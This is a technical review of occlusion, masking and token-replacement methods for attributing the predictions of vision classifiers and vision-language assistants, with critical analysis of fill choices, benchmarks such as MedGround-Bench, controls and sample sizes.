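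Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects LIME, an attribution method that, like RISE, hides random combinations of regions. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which regions are visible, and takes each region's weight as its importance. They made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, using 1,000 random combinations per image, and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed barely more than random maps would.

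In another test, they removed the top-ranked regions and counted how many predictions changed. ResNet-50's own LIME map changed its predictions no faster than a random map or a map made for ViT-S. ViT-S's own map changed its predictions fastest, followed by the map of a second ViT-S trained from a different random start, while the random map and the ResNet-50 map had little effect. This is better evidence for dropping patches than the colour test. Dropping patches involves no fill colour, so the ViT-S maps would agree in the colour test even if they were wrong.

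The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, but an appendix separates their effects. ViT-S with blacked-out patches showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so part of the reduction in bias comes from the architecture. Dropping the patches reduced the bias further.

Retraining also helped ResNet-50. After Jain and colleagues trained it on images with half of the patches blacked out, it kept its predictions for longer, and its own LIME map beat the others. ViT-S hardly changed when they trained it with dropped patches. They point out, though, that a retrained network is a different model, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original.

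Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, make leave-one-out maps by dropping each of a vision transformer's 196 patches in turn, then check whether the influential patches lie on the object or in the background. For 4,375 images, they also added noise to the pixels of the object or the background and compared the two effects. The two procedures agreed on whether the model relied more on the background than on the object for 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on the model and on how they summarised the map. The disagreement can't be attributed entirely to the fill, because the noise covered a whole region at once while the dropping removed one patch at a time.

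### How far the problem carries over to assistants

The vision encoders in the assistants described so far are transformers. We should expect blacked-out patches to cause less trouble for them than for ResNet-50, but they can still cause errors. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a vision transformer to detect brain tumours in scans and then blacked out patches away from a tumour. The prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible, and over many scans the errors tended towards "healthy".

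They measure this bias by how far masking shifts the overall mix of predictions. Let $p_c$ be the share of intact images that the model puts in class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked images:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model calls 50% of intact scans and 80% of masked scans healthy, the bias is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. This measure is crude. A random mask sometimes hides the tumour, which makes "healthy" a sensible answer, but that answer still counts towards the bias. And if masking changed equal numbers of answers from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour", the bias would be zero despite the errors.

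Sridhar and colleagues' remedy, MCal, corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. It takes the class scores $z$ for a masked image and learns a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that $Wz + b$ gives the prediction the model made for the intact image. This could suit an assistant's yes-or-no answers, but it is poorly suited to free text because $W$ would need about a billion entries for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They tested MCal on image classifiers, tabular data and a text-only language model, but not on a multimodal assistant.

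Assistants can also go wrong in ways that classifiers can't, because they aren't limited to a list of classes. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) gives an example in which blurring or masking the chickens in a picture of chickens near a fence led the model to describe dogs or cows that weren't there. An experimenter who only checks whether the answer still mentions chickens would count this as a clean removal. Some assistants also abstain when the image is damaged, and how often they do so depends on the fill. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), Lan, Walter and colleagues found that two models chose "unknown" about 80% of the time under heavy noise but less than 10% of the time under black.

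Dropping patches before the encoder would avoid fills, but it is awkward in an assistant. In LLaVA-1.5 it leaves the language model with fewer than the usual 576 visual tokens, which can have the same side effects as deleting tokens after the encoder. Models that merge blocks of neighbouring patches need each block to be complete, so an experimenter has to drop whole blocks. Users of closed models can't drop patches at all. Jain and colleagues' results also don't show how a language model responds to an image when some of its patches are missing from the sequence.

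### Black, grey, blur and noise

An ideal fill would remove all the content and leave the picture looking normal to the model. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found no fill that did both. They measured removal by how far a classifier's scores fell, and normality by how close the filled image stayed to ordinary images in the model's internal features. Fills that removed more content moved images further out of distribution, and painted-in backgrounds had the same trade-off.

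Each type of fill has a different weakness. Black erases colour and texture, but *Hide and Seek* (2026) notes that the flat patch it leaves can itself attract the model's attention. Blur keeps the region's average colour, and colours from just outside the region can bleed into it. Jain and colleagues found that blur reduced the bias in ResNet-50, but they could still roughly recognise the subject of a fully blurred photograph. According to *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), even heavy pixel noise generally leaves the meaning intact, so the paper recommends blacking out patches to remove content.

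Two studies that both report "zero masking" may have used different fills, because setting a pixel to zero gives black before normalisation but an average colour after it. Software usually normalises an image before encoding by subtracting an average colour from every pixel and dividing by a standard deviation. With the usual ImageNet average, a pixel set to zero after this step is a brownish grey with red, green and blue values of 124, 116 and 104. To get black at that stage, the experimenter has to set each colour channel to minus its mean divided by its standard deviation, as *Mask What Matters* (2026) sets out.

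The fill also affects which attribution method appears to be best. Picard and colleagues graded more than 15 methods by their deletion scores on a ResNet-50, and the order changed from fill to fill. They show that this happens even in a linear model,

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Painting the pixel black changes the score by $-w_i x_i$. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by $w_i/2$ on average. Compare a bright pixel ($x = 0.9$, $w = 0.5$) with a dark one ($x = 0.1$, $w = 2$). Under black the bright pixel has the larger effect, 0.45 against 0.2, and under noise the dark one does, 1 against 0.25. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the two removals ask different questions about the same model.

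The insertion score gave more consistent rankings, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because insertion starts from an image that is all fill and 80% of the score accumulates while the images are still far out of distribution. The deletion score accumulates mostly on images that are still fairly normal. When they showed the classifier images made only of fill, it confidently named a class for most fills. So the score of an "empty" image, from which Shapley values and insertion curves start, depends on the fill the experimenter chooses.

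Fewer studies have compared fills on assistants, and in those the choice of fill mostly mattered less. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared blur, zeros and noise for making saliency maps and found that blur gave the best balance and disturbed the input least. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the whole picture, then copied in the text positions' hidden states from a run with the picture intact. Qwen3-VL-4B then recognised objects correctly 81.9% of the time when the replacement was noise and 91.7% when it was black or white. On questions about spatial relations, accuracy differed by at most half a point across the three fills. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covered up to three quarters of the picture with grey squares, on twelve benchmarks and three models, and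 found the same broad pattern as with blur.

Changing the fill therefore tends not to change a broad conclusion about a benchmark, though it can change a single percentage by ten points. A saliency map for one picture is likely to be more sensitive to the fill than either. None of these studies repeats the eight-colour test of Jain and colleagues on an assistant.

### Painted-in backgrounds

Inpainting models can replace an object with a plausible background, such as filling in the street where a bus was. *What Do They See?* (2026), which removes objects from driving scenes one at a time, argues that this fill keeps the edited picture close to what the tested model saw in training, so a change in the output should reflect the missing object and not the editing.

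*Inpainting Insights* (2026) combines LIME with the inpainting model LaMa to explain an image classifier, and compares the result with ordinary fills on a photograph of a band-aid. Only the inpainted version ranked the band-aid as most important. The classifier's gradients also pointed to the band-aid, which makes the result more believable, but this is a single example.

The reasoning assumes that the object is completely gone, that nothing else has changed, and that the new background carries no evidence. The first assumption often fails because objects affect their surroundings. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared three removal tools with the help of five annotators, and still had to exclude some scenes edited with the chosen tool. In one kind of failure, the edit removed the car but left the red glare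 of its taillights.

Inpainting can also put back the content that was covered. *CAPTURe* (2025) uses it for this purpose in a task where assistants count objects, some of them behind a cover. Their counts were slightly more accurate when an inpainting model first filled the covered region. An experimenter who uses inpainting to remove one of several similar objects risks restoring it, since the most plausible fill for a gap in a row of bottles may be another bottle.

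A realistic fill also makes the result harder to interpret. A black square removes the information about the region, whereas a painted-in road gives the model evidence that there is no bus. If the answer changes from yes to no, the model may be responding correctly to the new road. The experiment then shows that the model can use information from that region, but not what it would answer if that information were missing.

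### Testing occlusion against known evidence

We rarely know which region an assistant really used, so it is hard to say whether a map is right. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, by Xiong, Jin and colleagues, tries to establish this before grading any maps. It starts with three collections of chest X-rays in which boxes mark the abnormal findings: ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. Every question has the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" and concerns a finding with a box, so the right answer is always yes. For each model, the benchmark, called MedGround-Bench, keeps a question only if it passes three filters:

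1. The model answers correctly with the X-ray intact.
2. RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, repaints the boxes so that the finding disappears, and the model's answer flips.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the boxes instead, once to remove the finding and once to remove any abnormality, and the answer stays the same both times.

The second filter tests whether the marked region is necessary for the answer. The third comes close to testing whether the region is sufficient, since the answer must stay the same when the rest of the X-ray is repainted.

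Xiong and colleagues started from 6,170 questions and six open models: two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and two versions of MedGemma, which has medical training. Each model answered once directly and once after written reasoning, which made 74,040 combinations of question, model and answering mode. The filters kept about 5% of these, leaving 3,940 samples, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning.

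The filters discarded many correct answers. Gemma 3 4B answered 84.7% of the ImaGenome questions correctly without reasoning, but only 3.0% of the questions passed all the filters. A model that answered yes to every question would get them all right, but none would pass the second filter.

They then graded 11 attribution methods by IoU, the area shared by the predicted and marked regions divided by their combined area. Their sliding square and RISE used 8-by-8-pixel black squares on 224-by-224-pixel X-rays. They also introduced MedFocus, which uses 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and four pairs, such as both lungs. MedFocus finds these regions by matching the X-ray to an annotated healthy one. It then paints a black box over each region or pair and adds up the drops in log-probability over the words of the original answer. It selects the region or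 pair with the largest total as the attribution. If no region lowers the answer's probability by more than a quarter, MedFocus marks the whole X-ray.

For direct answers, the IoU percentages of MedFocus and five of the 11 methods were:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| GradCAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
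| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Asking the model, then segmenting | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

ImaGenome's boxes cover so much of each X-ray that a vague map does well, which makes plain occlusion look poor. Gradient-weighted attention came second there, with areas that contained nearly all of the marked evidence (99.9% recall) but lay mostly outside it (39.3% precision). Plain occlusion, which uses a sliding square, had 60.3% precision and 36.7% recall. On VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are much smaller, plain occlusion beat all ten of the other existing methods.

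Part of the sliding square's low score comes from how its maps were converted into boxes. Xiong and colleagues kept only the top tenth of the non-zero values in each map, which suits small findings better than a whole lung. When they tuned this threshold for each method and model, the sliding square's IoU over all three collections rose from 20.4% to 25.8%, which closes just under a third of the gap to MedFocus, at 37.9%.

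The small size of the squares also puts occlusion at a disadvantage. A disease that affects a whole lung is visible in many places, so hiding one 8-pixel square leaves plenty of evidence. This is the redundancy problem of leave-one-out effects. Such cases are common in the benchmark: on ImaGenome, findings that span more than two anatomical regions make up 27.8% of the original questions and 44.7% of the retained ones. RISE should cope better in principle, but here it had only 64 random masks to rank 784 squares, so its averages are very noisy.

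### What lies behind MedFocus's lead

MedFocus has an advantage over the other methods on ImaGenome because its 11 regions and its healthy reference X-rays come from that dataset, which also marks findings by anatomical region. MedFocus therefore chooses from a short list that usually contains a region close to the marked one, while the sliding square has to build a region from scratch. On VinDr-CXR, where the boxes don't follow this list, MedFocus's lead shrinks from 32 points to about one, and the sliding square is more precise, at 22.1% against 16.0%.

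MedFocus's lead doesn't come only from the shared list, because MedFocus is still 12 points ahead on PadChest-GR. Xiong and colleagues also tested a seventh model, Lingshu-7B, on which MedFocus led by 26.7% to 20.1% for VinDr-CXR, though with only 41 samples.

It would be more informative to compare MedFocus with a method that always selects both lungs. On ImaGenome, the marked region includes a lung in 767 of 804 samples, and MedFocus's attribution includes the left lung in 75% of cases and the right lung in 74%. On the 35 samples where the marked region includes the outline of the heart, MedFocus's lead over the sliding square is much smaller, at 45.4% against 39.1%.

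The average also gives more weight to the models on which MedFocus works best. The two MedGemma models supply 505 of the 804 ImaGenome samples, and MedFocus scores 58.2% and 60.4% on them. If we give all six models equal weight, MedFocus's score falls from 54.3% to 49.9%.

Xiong and colleagues also varied how MedFocus removes a region, which gives a direct comparison of fills on assistants. The IoU percentages over all three collections were:

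| Area removed | Painted-in tissue (RadEdit) | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Box around the region | 32.3 | 37.9 |

They conclude that black boxes give the strongest signal, but the table shows a clear advantage only when black fill and boxes are combined. With exact outlines, black is only about one point better than painted-in tissue, and boxes are no better than outlines when the fill is painted-in tissue.

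This result is still surprising, because the benchmark contains only cases in which a RadEdit edit changed the answer, which should have given RadEdit the advantage. The black boxes may do better because they leave no silhouette. Goldshmidt likewise attributes the weaker results of exact masks on photographs to the silhouette they leave. Black boxes may also do better because they favour large regions, which suits large annotations. Nearly all of their gain over painted-in boxes is in recall, which rises from 64.8% to 77.7%, while precision hardly changes. X-rays may also be a special case, because air appears dark in them, so a black area is less foreign there than in a photograph.

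The filters limit what these scores can show. They keep only cases in which editing one known area flips the answer, and removal methods should do best on such cases. If a model recognises an enlarged heart from its width relative to the chest, the marked box may not capture the evidence, and the filters may exclude the case. MedGround-Bench therefore can't be used to measure how often occlusion misleads when the evidence is spread out or redundant with something outside the boxes. It also contains no case in which the model correctly answered no.

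### Controls for occlusion

The simplest control is to apply the same fill to an irrelevant region of the same size. Let $s(I)$ be the score of the original answer for the intact picture $I$, $I_R$ the picture with region $R$ filled, and $I_{C_1}, \dots, I_{C_k}$ the pictures with $k$ control regions filled instead. The total effect then splits into two parts:

$$s(I) - s(I_R) = \underbrace{s(I) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s(I_{C_j})}_{\text{effect of the fill anywhere}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s(I_{C_j}) - s(I_R)}_{\text{effect specific to } R}$$

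As a control, Xiong and colleagues blacked out one other region per X-ray, the reflection of MedFocus's black box through the centre of the picture. The original answer had an average probability of 0.22 with the selected region black and 0.57 with the control region black. The difference of 0.35 suggests that the box's location matters, not just its presence. The control box evidently lowered the probability too. If the average was 0.95 for the intact X-rays, for example, 0.38 of the 0.73 drop would occur wherever the box was placed.

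Two features of this test can bias the specific effect in opposite directions. MedFocus selects the region with the largest drop out of 15, so the selected region would tend to show a larger drop than a control even if the drops were pure noise. Choosing the region with one fill and measuring its effect with another would reduce this problem. The control, a reflection of the selected box, lands largely on the other lung when the box covers one lung. If both lungs show the disease, the control also removes evidence, making the specific effect too small.

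Several control regions are better than one. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares blurring an object's box with blurring several places that don't overlap either object in question. The effect of blurring other places, relative to blurring the object, was larger when LLaVA answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This suggests that the model had not detected the object properly, which the drop for the object's box alone would not have revealed.

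The control region also has to match the target region's size in practice. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurs the object named in the question, but blurs the whole picture if its detector can't find that object. This happened in under 3% of cases on two benchmarks and in about 19% on a third, HallusionBench, which contains many charts. Results from whole-picture and single-region blurs should not be averaged together. The control region should also match in contrast, since a black square changes a dark wall much less than it changes a white plate.

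Filling the removed area with a painted-in background requires additional controls. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also runs the image editor that removes objects with an instruction to preserve the picture, then checks whether the assistant's answer changes. This catches changes that the editor makes to any picture it processes, but not errors that arise only when it has to invent a background, so the study also compares removing relevant objects with removing irrelevant ones.

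Another check is to change the inpainting model. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from scenes to study which ones matter most to descriptions, and found that 19 models matched people less well than people matched each other. It then remade all 1,306 edited scenes with a different type of inpainting model, and the gap remained. A single inpainting model can also provide several versions. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) generates five completions for every masked picture without giving the inpainting model the question or the answer. If the assistant's answer varies between completions, it depends on what the inpainting model put in the masked region.

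Running several fills on the same region takes little compute and is often informative. If the score falls under black, grey, blur and an inpainted background, the lost content is probably the cause. If it falls only under black, the cause is less clear. The black patch may have disturbed the model, or the blur may have left enough of the object to recognise and the inpainting may have restored some of the evidence. Filling a control region with black helps to separate these explanations. Agreement between fills can also mislead if they all leave the same silhouette, so at least one fill should cover a box instead of following the object's outline.

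## Replacing the visual tokens that cover an object

Because the encoder mixes information between patches, the visual tokens at a cup's position may not hold most of the model's information about the cup. Neo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Phi, a similar assistant with a different language model. They asked whether information about an object stays at the object's position or whether the model relies on a few background tokens that summarise the whole picture.

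### One small object per photograph

The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose COCO photographs with fewer than four labelled objects, one of which covers 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels and is the only one of its kind.
2. Cover that object with noise and run the model on both versions. Keep the photograph only if the model identifies the object in the original and misses it in the noisy copy. This left 4,318 photographs.
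3. Go back to the original photograph, run it through the encoder and projector, and replace chosen visual tokens with an average token computed over 50,000 ImageNet images.
4. Ask about the object and count how many of the previously correct answers are now wrong.

Neo and colleagues used the noise only to select photographs. They chose mean replacement because visual tokens usually have much larger norms than text tokens, and an average token roughly preserves the usual norm. They asked the model for a description, a yes-or-no answer or the answer to a specific question. For the specific questions, they picked 100 photographs by hand and avoided objects that the question would give away, such as a pillow on a bed.

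The table shows the percentage of correct answers lost. A ring is the layer of tokens immediately around the object.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | LLaVA-1.5: description | Yes or no | Specific question | LLaVA-Phi: description | Yes or no | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33 | 15 | 33 | 47 | 28 | 42 |
| Object and one ring (33.4) | 72 | 51 | 87 | 83 | 86 | 96 |
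| Object and two rings (60) | 77 | 64 | 92 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Random (60) | 7 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Random (250) | 24 | 0 | 17 | 21 | 2 | 15 |

The abstract reports that accuracy drops by over 70% when "object-specific tokens are removed". For LLaVA-1.5, this is true only if the ring of tokens around the object counts as part of it. Replacing only the object's own tokens lowered accuracy by a third on descriptions and by 15% on yes-or-no questions. The drop on yes-or-no questions stayed below 70% even when two surrounding rings were also replaced.

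For objects this small, the ring makes up most of the replaced area, about 21 of 33 tokens. The encoder may have copied information about the object into the ring, the object's outline may be off by a patch, or the model may need the immediate surroundings to recognise the object. Replacing the ring while keeping the object would help distinguish these possibilities, but Neo and colleagues did not do this. Their random tokens are also scattered over the picture, so they don't show the effect of replacing a compact block of 33 tokens elsewhere.

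Neo and colleagues also compared the object's tokens with those ranked highest by integrated gradients, a standard attribution method. This method moves the input in small steps from an uninformative starting point to its actual value, adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along the way, and multiplies each token's total by how far that token moved. They used 50 steps and measured the sensitivity of the answer "Yes" when the model was asked whether the object was in the picture. Replacing the 40 top-ranked tokens made LLaVA-1.5 stop mentioning the object in 49% of its descriptions, compared with 2% for 40 random tokens and 72% for the tokens covering the object and the ring around it.

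So the object's position was a better guide than the gradients to which tokens the model needed, at least for descriptions. However, the gradients ranked tokens for the yes-or-no question, so their ranking may be less suited to descriptions. The top-ranked tokens may also lie partly on the object, so the 49% loss isn't evidence that the model gets information about the object from tokens elsewhere in the image.

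### How many photographs the percentages come from

The LLaVA-1.5 results for descriptions and yes-or-no answers probably come from about 40 of the dataset's 4,318 photographs. Neo and colleagues don't state the sample size for each column, but their percentages fit samples of about that size. The description losses of 33.33%, 71.79% and 76.92% are exactly 13, 28 and 30 out of 39, and the yes-or-no losses for the same tokens are 6, 20 and 25 out of 39. The description losses for random tokens fit a sample of 41 instead. With a sample of several hundred, some of the percentages would almost certainly have fallen between these fractions.

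The results for the specific questions are consistent with a sample of 90, perhaps the 100 hand-picked photographs minus ten that the model got wrong to begin with. The LLaVA-Phi results are consistent with samples of about 1,140 descriptions, 488 yes-or-no answers and 53 specific questions.

The 72% figure is 28 losses out of 39, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 83%. The advantage over integrated gradients is only nine photographs (28 against 19). I would therefore rely more on the LLaVA-Phi results, where the samples for descriptions and yes-or-no answers are much larger and the ring makes an equally clear difference.

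### Register tokens

The alternative Neo and colleagues considered, that a few tokens summarise the picture, comes from research on vision encoders. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch vectors in the encoder DINOv2 were roughly ten times as long as the others. These long vectors appeared mostly in plain background, at patches that looked like their neighbours.

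Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single vectors to find out what the vectors contained. Classifiers given long vectors were worse at predicting the patch's position than those given ordinary vectors (22.8% accuracy against 41.7%), but much better at classifying the whole picture (85.2% against 10.8% on a benchmark of car types). Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder reuses uninformative patches to store global information. When they gave the encoder spare tokens, called registers, to store this information, the long vectors disappeared. Researchers who study assistants now often call the long patch vectors themselves register tokens.

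Neo and colleagues counted a token as a register if its length was more than two standard deviations above the mean, which gave 3.1 tokens per picture. When they replaced these tokens, LLaVA-1.5 lost 5% of its descriptions, 3% of its answers to specific questions and none of its yes-or-no answers. LLaVA-Phi lost 8%, 2% and 0%.

The small size of the objects may be part of the reason. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found three to five such tokens per picture in LLaVA-1.5 7B, as reported in *To Sink or Not to Sink*. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's version of these tokens named the object's category correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for ordinary tokens. It identified which quarter of the picture the object was in only 31.0% of the time, compared with 29.5% for ordinary tokens and 25% for guessing. These tokens seem to summarize the main subject and the scene, and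 the summary may leave out a small object such as a cup on a bench. Luo and colleagues also found that the model did well on questions about the whole scene when it had only these tokens, and that removing them improved its answers about local details.

But object size can't be the whole explanation. The objects in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiments covered 8% of LLaVA's tokens on average, compared with about 2% in Neo and colleagues' photographs. Replacing the register tokens still barely changed the share of objects that LLaVA-1.5 7B named, which went from 58.1% to 59.5%. More probably, the register tokens hold some information about the object, but the model can name the object without it because the object's own tokens are still there.

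Researchers disagree about how much information these tokens contain. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) describes earlier findings that the long vectors are almost the same from one image to another, but concludes that registers carry information about the image. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) disrupted token features in DINOv2. Disrupting the features of the added registers lowered the similarity to the original representation by 48%, while doing the same to the long patch vectors lowered it by only 0.3%.

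*See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that an assistant also loses little performance when text tokens can't attend to the visual tokens that draw unusually high attention in the language model. Luo and colleagues point out that these can include both long vectors from the encoder and tokens that become prominent only inside the language model, so the result isn't evidence about registers alone.

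### The same design with painted-out objects

Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B and with InternVL3.5 8B. They started from 6,403 objects in COCO photographs whose labels they had corrected, each covering between 0.4% and 60% of the picture. They used the inpainting model LaMa to remove each object and fill in the background, instead of covering the object with noise. They kept an object only if the model identified it in the original and missed it in the edited copy. Only 2,248 objects, or 35%, met this condition for all three models.

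The experimenters then replaced tokens with an average token while the models listed the objects in the original picture, choosing from COCO's categories. A token belonged to the object if its patch overlapped the object's outline by at least one pixel. The table shows the percentage of objects the models named.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
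| None | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Object without its outermost layer | 55.3 | 65.5 | 81.9 |
| Whole object | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Object and one ring | 11.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| Top-ranked by integrated gradients, similar number | 44.0 | 49.2 | 71.0 |
| Random, 48% of all tokens | 54.8 | 61.3 | 81.7 |

The first row is odd, because the filter should have left only objects that the models identify. Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't explain why LLaVA-1.5 7B names only 58% of them. The filter probably used a different question or a different standard of success. Replacing the whole object reduced the score by 67% of its starting value for LLaVA-1.5 7B, 52% for the 13B version and 60% for InternVL3.5.

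LLaVA-1.5 7B thus lost about twice the share it had lost in Neo and colleagues' descriptions, this time without the ring. The objects were larger here, so a one-patch error at the edge mattered less, and the questions also differed. The ring still had an effect, but a much smaller one than the object itself.

Replacing an object's interior tokens but keeping its outermost layer had little effect. In LLaVA, this replaced 3% of all tokens, compared with 8% for the whole object, and lowered the 7B model's score by 2.8 points. Replacing the outermost layer as well lowered the score by another 35.9 points. Nobody replaced the outermost layer while keeping the interior, so these results don't show that the outermost layer holds the important information. The interior might have been enough by itself.

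Replacing random tokens gives a similar result. When 48% of all tokens were replaced at random, an object lost about half of its tokens on average, but LLaVA-1.5 7B still named nearly as many objects as before. The contrast with the whole-object result shows both that the background is unimportant and that a model can often name an object from a scattered half of its tokens.

This redundancy helps explain why integrated gradients did worse. A ranking of individual tokens may include only some of the substitutes, while replacing every token on the object removes them together. The gap was largest in InternVL3.5, where replacing the top-ranked 16% of tokens lowered performance by 12.3 points and replacing the object's tokens lowered it by 50.1.

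Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the same order on 1,957 objects from Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs. Replacing the object's tokens reduced the share of objects named from 73% to 31% in LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 83% to 55% in the 13B version and from 97% to 53% in InternVL3.5. Replacing an equal number of random tokens made almost no difference. Even on filtered pictures, the 13B model still named about two thirds of the objects it had named before.

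### Enlarging and scrambling an object

The same study also asked the models to draw a box around a named object. The score is the percentage of boxes whose IoU with the true box meets a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Replacing the object's tokens reduced this score from 35.3% to 5.9% in LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 72.6% to 11.3% in InternVL3.5.

To find out what determines where the models' predicted boxes end, Schaumlöffel and colleagues enlarged objects without changing the image. They copied randomly chosen tokens from inside the object into one or two rings around it. For a face, this could put a token from an eye below the mouth. The predicted boxes grew with the enlarged region, so they evidently follow the area that object tokens cover, even if the object's parts are in the wrong places. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this "containerization".

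They then shuffled the tokens within the object or across the whole picture:

| Tokens shuffled | LLaVA-1.5 7B: box | Naming | LLaVA-1.5 13B: box | Naming | InternVL3.5 8B: box | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 47.0 | 65.3 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Within the object | 35.3 | 58.4 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 37.7 | 83.2 |
| Whole picture | 1.9 | 62.4 | 0.3 | 67.0 | 4.7 | 81.2 |

Shuffling the tokens within the object reduced LLaVA's box score only slightly but nearly halved InternVL3.5's. Schaumlöffel and colleagues say the reduction is only slight, which fits LLaVA better than the newer InternVL3.5, whose boxes seem to depend on the order of the tokens inside the object too.

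Even shuffling the tokens of the whole picture barely changed how any of the models named objects. If the language model had to assemble a bicycle from wheels and a frame in the right places, shuffling should have made it fail. The encoder apparently does most of this assembly beforehand, and individual tokens carry enough of the result for the language model to name the object.

InternVL3.5's two views of the picture, the thumbnail and the tiles, are largely substitutes for naming an object, as described earlier, but for boxes this depends on the object's size. Replacing the tokens of a small object (under 32 by 32 pixels) reduced the box score by 64.8% in the thumbnail alone and by 54.3% in the tiles alone. These drops add up to more than 100%, so InternVL3.5 often needs both views to place a small object. For objects over 96 by 96 pixels, replacing the thumbnail's tokens reduced the score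 by 26.1%, while replacing those in the tiles raised it by 6.5%.

### Videos and spatial questions

In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to assistants that answer questions about videos. They used only questions that needed information from several frames and that the model got wrong once they masked the critical object. A version of LLaVA-NeXT trained on images kept 89.4% of its correct open-ended answers when they replaced 900 random tokens, but only 18.1% when they replaced the tokens covering the object, 354 on average.

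The effect was weaker in LLaVA-OneVision. Its image-trained version kept 40.5% of its answers without the object's tokens. It also lost about 15% in the controls, whether they removed 13 register tokens, 100 random tokens or 900. A loss that doesn't grow with the number of tokens removed can't come mainly from missing content. It may reflect a small disturbance that changes low-confidence answers. Subtracting this 15-point loss reduces the loss specific to the object from 59.5 points to about 45.

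Zhang and colleagues also overwrote an object's visual tokens with the vector that the language model uses for the object's name, such as "towel" for a towel. The video-trained LLaVA-NeXT recovered from 17.3% to 82.9%, while a wrong word made it perform worse. This is good evidence that overwriting those positions doesn't by itself prevent the model from answering. It is weaker evidence about vision, because they had in effect put the answer into the input and the model may have copied it.

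In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu and colleagues showed that the importance of an object's tokens depends heavily on the question. They used 614 photographs of household objects and furniture in which one object stands to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. Replacing one object's tokens reduced Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score for drawing a box around it from 84.5% to 19.6%, but reduced the model's accuracy in saying where that object stood relative to the other only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing a ring of neighbouring tokens as well reduced this accuracy to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% when the same number of random tokens were replaced.

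Liu and colleagues conclude that the model can judge a spatial relation without locating the object precisely. That seems right, but the model may still have had information about the object's rough location. The other object remained visible each time, and a compact patch of identical average tokens could itself mark where the missing object was. The LLaVA-1.5 7B results are uninformative here because that model's accuracy on these four-way questions was already at chance (24.8%) before any tokens were replaced.

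### What the filters do to the conclusion

Neo et al. and Schaumlöffel et al. both kept only pictures in which the model fails once the object's pixels are removed. This selection guarantees that the answer depends on those pixels, so the studies' real finding is where the information is located after the encoder has processed the picture.

The large losses from replacing an object's own tokens are evidence that much of the necessary information stays at or near the object's position. The filters don't guarantee this result. Noise or inpainting changes the picture before encoding, so it removes the object from the register tokens and neighbouring tokens as well as from the object's own. If the encoder had moved everything about the object into the register tokens, the same pictures would have passed the filter, but replacing the object's own tokens would have done little.

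The size of the losses describes only the selected cases. Suppose a model names 100 objects correctly and 60 of them pass the filter. If replacing the object's tokens makes two thirds of those 60 answers wrong, the loss is 67% in the filtered set. The other 40 answers stayed correct when the object's pixels were removed, so most of them would probably stay correct when its tokens are replaced too. The loss over all 100 answers would be closer to 40%.

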